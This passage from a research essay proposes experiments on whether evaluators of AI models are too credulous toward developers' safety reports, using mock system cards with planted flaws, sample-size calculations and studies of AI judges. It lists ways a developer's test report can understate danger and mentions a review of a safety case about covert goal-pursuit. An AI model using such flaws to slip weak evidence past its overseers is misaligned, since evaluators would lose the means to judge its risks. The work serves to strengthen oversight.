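The experimenter should also ask evaluators beforehand how likely the model is to exceed the threshold, because an evaluator with good reason to think a model safe can reasonably doubt a crude test that indicates danger. The answers would help to separate two explanations that the audit experiments could not. If people are less critical of results they expect, evaluators who expect danger should rate the crude test higher when it indicates danger. These evaluators should instead rate it higher when it indicates safety if people are less critical of results that save them work.

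Psychiatrists in one study showed the opposite of the predicted pattern. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists an abstract of an invented trial of a new antipsychotic. The 393 included in the analysis rated its credibility at 4.3 out of 10 on average when the drug beat an established one, and at 5.1 when it did no better. The researchers suggest this is because psychiatrists know that journals favour positive results. But the favourable abstract also reported very few side effects, so it may have seemed too good to be true.

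AI evaluators, especially those who already worry about AI, could be just as wary of a developer's good news. This prediction seems the most likely of the six to fail.

### Prediction 3: provenance changes ratings more than verdicts

An evaluator might rate a report as less reliable because the developer wrote it and then rely on it anyway, much as auditors in the Netherlands recognised that a memo was thin but chose similar discount rates. To test this, an experimenter labels the same test report as the developer's work, as an outside body's work passed on by the developer, or as an outside body's work sent directly to the evaluator. Evaluators rate the report's reliability and then estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous.

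The report has to be almost the only evidence in the file. If it were one of ten documents, a careful evaluator would rate it lower but barely change the verdict, and the prediction would come true even though the evaluator had reasoned well.

Ratings and verdicts use different scales, so the experimenter would express the label's effect on each in standard deviations and test the difference between the two effects directly. A statistically significant effect on ratings and no significant effect on verdicts wouldn't be enough, because the two effects could still be about the same size. The prediction fails if the label moves verdicts at least as much as it moves ratings.

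It also fails if the label affects neither, and medical research suggests this could happen. Half of the psychiatrists in the Dutch trial read that a drug company had funded the study and that one of its authors was a consultant for the company. They rated the study's credibility at 4.6 on average, compared with 4.8 among those who read no disclosure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet when Tijdink and colleagues asked the psychiatrists whether a drug company can influence a study's results, their agreement averaged 8 out of 10. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, likewise found no evidence that such disclosures greatly affected confidence in a study's conclusions.

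Some readers may have skipped the disclosure, and they can't discount for a source they didn't notice. An experimenter should therefore ask evaluators at the end who produced the report. Evaluators' own ties to developers are also worth recording. Psychiatrists who had recently met a drug company's representative gave credibility ratings about 0.6 points higher than the others, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways, since the meetings weren't randomly assigned.

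### Prediction 4: a good record lowers scrutiny of unrelated claims

Suppose outsiders have confirmed a developer's last few scores on hacking tests, and the developer now claims that its filters block dangerous biology questions. If the evaluator can read the transcripts behind the new claim, the old scores add little evidence. But an evaluator reassured by those scores might read fewer transcripts.

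The experimenter tells one group that outsiders confirmed the fictional developer's earlier scores, a second group that the scores proved wrong, and a third group nothing. All three receive the same folder of transcripts, a few of which show the filter failing. The experimenter records how many transcripts each evaluator opens, how many questions they ask, and whether they notice the failures. The third group, which the audit experiment on managers' past estimates lacked, would show whether a good record makes evaluators more lenient or a bad one makes them stricter. The prediction fails if evaluators told of a good record open about as many transcripts and notice the failures about as often as those told nothing.

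Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, study a question fairly close to this one. They asked people to check an AI model's answers after telling them that the model was usually but not always right. In the second study, people grew more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Everyone was told about the same good record, so the study can't show whether that record caused the rise in confidence. Repeating it with a group that knows nothing about the model's accuracy would be an inexpensive first test.

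### Prediction 5: findings soften more when the developer can end access

This prediction concerns what evaluators publish, so it makes sense to start with real documents. But a simple count of criticisms can mislead, because the developer may revise its own report between drafts, as Anthropic did during METR's 2025 review.

A researcher would need the earlier and later versions of many reviews, along with the contracts they were done under. Coders who don't know the developer or the contract terms would rate how severe each finding sounds in each version. They would then check whether a fix by the developer or new evidence explains each change. A finding counts as softened only if it sounds less severe in the later version and neither explains why. The prediction fails if softening is no more common where the developer can end access at will than where the evaluator's access is secure.

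METR reports that Anthropic's prepublication check of the 2025 review led to no modifications, and that METR changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of it. This is only one case, and the developer had volunteered for the review. An evaluator that expects trouble may also leave a criticism out of its first draft, so drafts won't show every criticism withheld. There may be too few reviews to compare, and evaluators with secure access may be more willing to criticise for reasons unrelated to that access. Following the same evaluator before and after its terms change would reduce some of these problems.

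An experiment could avoid the last problem. Evaluators receive a finished set of notes on a fictional model, write a draft, read mild objections from the developer, and submit a final version. Half are told that the developer will choose who tests its next model, and the other half that a regulator will choose. If both groups soften their findings equally, that would be only weak evidence against the prediction, because losing access to a fictional model isn't much of a threat.

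### Prediction 6: changing the order of work helps more than urging scepticism

A manager who wants more critical reviews can send evaluators a memo about scepticism, which takes almost no effort, or withhold the system card until they have written down their estimates. The prediction is that estimating first will do more to improve evaluators' ability to tell flawed cards from sound ones. An experimenter can test this with four groups: one gets the memo, one estimates first, one does both and one does neither. The prediction fails if the memo improves that ability as much as estimating first does.

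Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found that emails reminding scientific reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist probably have little or no effect on how completely papers report their methods and results. Training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to find errors.

Evidence from AI judges is less favourable to the prediction. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) copied experiments from published machine-learning papers, added one deliberate flaw to each copy, and had AI models pick the sounder design in each pair. The models did better on difficult pairs when the prompt said that one design was flawed, and naming the type of flaw brought the largest further gain.

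Those instructions gave the models accurate information about the task, because every pair contained a flawed design. Suspicion could therefore never lead a model to report a flaw in a pair that had none. Evaluators can't learn from a memo urging general scepticism whether anything is wrong or where to look. A useful fifth group would receive a specific instruction, such as to check whether the model's tools worked during the test. If that helped as much as estimating first, managers could get the same benefit without changing anyone's schedule.

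### A full experiment with mock system cards

One experiment could test the first and last predictions together. It needs eight short system cards from fictional developers, each in a sound and a flawed version that are otherwise identical. Ebadian and colleagues made their pairs in a similar way, changing only about 2% of the text in a typical case. These flaws would suit a system card:

- A tool crashed in a third of the hacking runs, and the developer counted those runs as failures.
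- The developer tested an earlier version of the model than the one it is releasing.
- The new model got one attempt at each task and the older model got ten, which hides how much the new one has improved.
- The appendix lists eight tests, but the summary reports only the five with reassuring results.

The other four cards should include some flaws that make the model look more dangerous than it is, such as a leaked answer key that raised its score. Otherwise an evaluator who always assumes the worst would do too well. Some of the sound versions should report a surprising but correct result. The audit experiment on gross profit had no such case.

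Each participant reviews all eight cards, four flawed and four sound, in random order, and never sees both versions of the same card. Participants aren't told how many are flawed. They all get the background for each card, and those in the estimate-first group write down the scores they expect before opening the card. Half of each group receive a memo about scepticism. For every card, participants accept the developer's main claim or object to it, and give their reasons. At 40 minutes a card, the work takes a little over five hours.

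The invented results below show why false alarms (objections to sound cards) matter as much as hits.

| Possible result | Objections to flawed cards | Objections to sound cards | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the card first | 34% | 20% | 0.43 |
| Estimated first and judged better | 54% | 20% | 0.94 |
| Estimated first and became more suspicious | 54% | 37% | 0.43 |

An experiment with only flawed cards couldn't distinguish the last two rows. In a similar case, Recchia and colleagues found that showing people arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the AI model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage.

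Participants can also object to a flawed card for a bad reason, so coders who don't know each participant's group should read the reasons and separately count the hits that identified the planted flaw.

Good pairs are hard to make. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning check a sample of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, and estimate that 86% of the flaws in the pairs were real and mattered. For most of the rejected pairs, the checkers agreed that the edit changed the experiment but did not agree that the change clearly made the experiment worse. For mock system cards, several specialists should check each pair independently, and the experimenter should keep only the pairs they agree on.

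The specialists will see the two versions side by side, which makes a flaw much easier to spot. All the AI models did worse when they scored each design on its own than when they compared the two directly. The best, Claude Opus 5, gave the sound design the higher score only 69% of the time (guessing would give 50%). So the cards need a trial run with people who see only one version of each. If nobody finds the flaw in a card, that card can't be used to test whether a remedy works.

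The AI models also tended to prefer flawed designs that looked more specific or transparent. Human evaluators might make the same mistake, so the flawed versions should not consistently contain more detail than the sound ones.

### How many people the experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. For two equal groups in which shares p₁ and p₂ find an error, the number of people needed in each is roughly:

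n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p is the average of the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% two-sided test, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of success. The 13% and 54% detection rates in the gross-profit experiment give (1.31 + 0.51)² / 0.41², or about 20 people per group.

| Find the error after reading the card first | Find it after estimating first | People per group |
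|---|---|---|
| 13% | 54% | 20 |
| 13% | 33.5% | 66 |
| 33.5% | 54% | 90 |
| 44% | 54% | 390 |

Planning for 20 people per group would be unwise, because the original gap of 41 points came from one small experiment, and first estimates of an effect often turn out to be too large. Assuming half that gap is safer, and requires 66 people per group if the detection rates are closer to 13%, or 90 if they are closer to 54%. Ruling out a gain of ten points takes about as many people as detecting one, so a small study can support the first prediction much more easily than it can refute it.

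These figures cover hits only, with one flawed card per person. Measuring false alarms as well adds noise. Suppose estimating first raises hits from 34% to 54% and leaves false alarms at 20%. If each person reviews one flawed card and one sound one, a study would need about 156 people per group to detect the increase in the gap between the two rates.

Giving each person more cards reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who misses one flaw is more likely to miss another. If the correlation between one person's answers to similar cards is 0.2, four cards of each kind provide as much information as 2.5 independent ones, and about 62 people per group are enough. The 0.2 is a guess, so a trial run would have to measure the actual correlation.

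The same 125 or so people can test both changes if half of them estimate first and half of each group receives the memo. Showing that one change helps more than the other takes more people, because both effects are uncertain. If estimating first improves the difference by 20 points and the memo does nothing, it takes about 250 people to show that estimating first works better.

Researchers who test all six predictions should also name one main measure for each in advance. If none of the predictions were true, six independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one apparent success about 26% of the time.

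### Few professionals, and imperfect stand-ins

Medical journals can run large experiments on their reviewers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used a trial that randomised 607 reviewers at the *BMJ* alone. Nobody seems to have published a count of professional AI evaluators, but it would probably be difficult to find 250 with time to spare.

If 60 evaluators took part, with 30 in each group and one flawed card per person, the experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 34 percentage points, such as 20% against 54%. Evaluators at the same organisation share methods and talk to each other, so 60 people from four organisations would provide less information than 60 unconnected people. Once evaluators heard about the planted flaws, the experimenter would need new cards.

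Graduate students and engineers who work on machine learning are much easier to recruit than professionals, and they can understand a system card. But they may know less about how safety tests fail, and listing a test's weaknesses hardly affected the students in Glover and colleagues' experiment. A remedy that fails with students might therefore still work with professionals. A remedy that works with students might also have no effect on professionals, because they may already follow it.

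AI judges cost far less again. Gozel's whole study, with 18 runs and more than 1,600 programs, cost about £27 in model use. But AI judges differ from one another as well as from people. On the task where the more advanced judge missed 90 and 93 of 96 faulty programs, a smaller, cheaper one missed only four. AI models also picked the sound design in *Tampered ML* more often when they read it first, for reasons Ebadian and colleagues can't explain. AI judges' results therefore aren't good evidence of how a person would react to a developer's claims, but they matter directly where evaluators use AI to read transcripts. AI judges could also help to screen out cards that are too easy.

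Even professionals would behave less naturally with a mock card than in a real review, because they would have no model to test, nobody at the developer to question, and only 40 minutes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives an idea of how much time a more realistic test would take. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total, reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own.

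DeepMind assumed that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause serious harm. The reviewers challenged this by citing two accidents that involved no stealth: a faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a coding error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Reviewers are unlikely to develop an objection like that in 40 minutes, so a short experiment mostly tests whether people notice errors in the text itself.

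Forty reviews on that scale would be enough to detect the full gap of 41 points, but they would take about 13 years of one person's work. Detecting half the gap could take 180 reviews, or 60 years. The mock-card experiment with 125 people would take about 125 working days.

An easier way to make the test more realistic is to randomise part of an assessment that an organisation already has to do. The DeepMind reviewers each read the safety case alone before working as a group, and they recommend that reviewers do their own analysis of how harm could occur and compare it with the developer's. An organisation could have a randomly chosen half of its team do that analysis before opening the developer's report, then compare the problems each half found before the two halves met. A single review would provide little evidence, but several organisations could pool their results. Without planted errors,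 nobody would know which objections were right.
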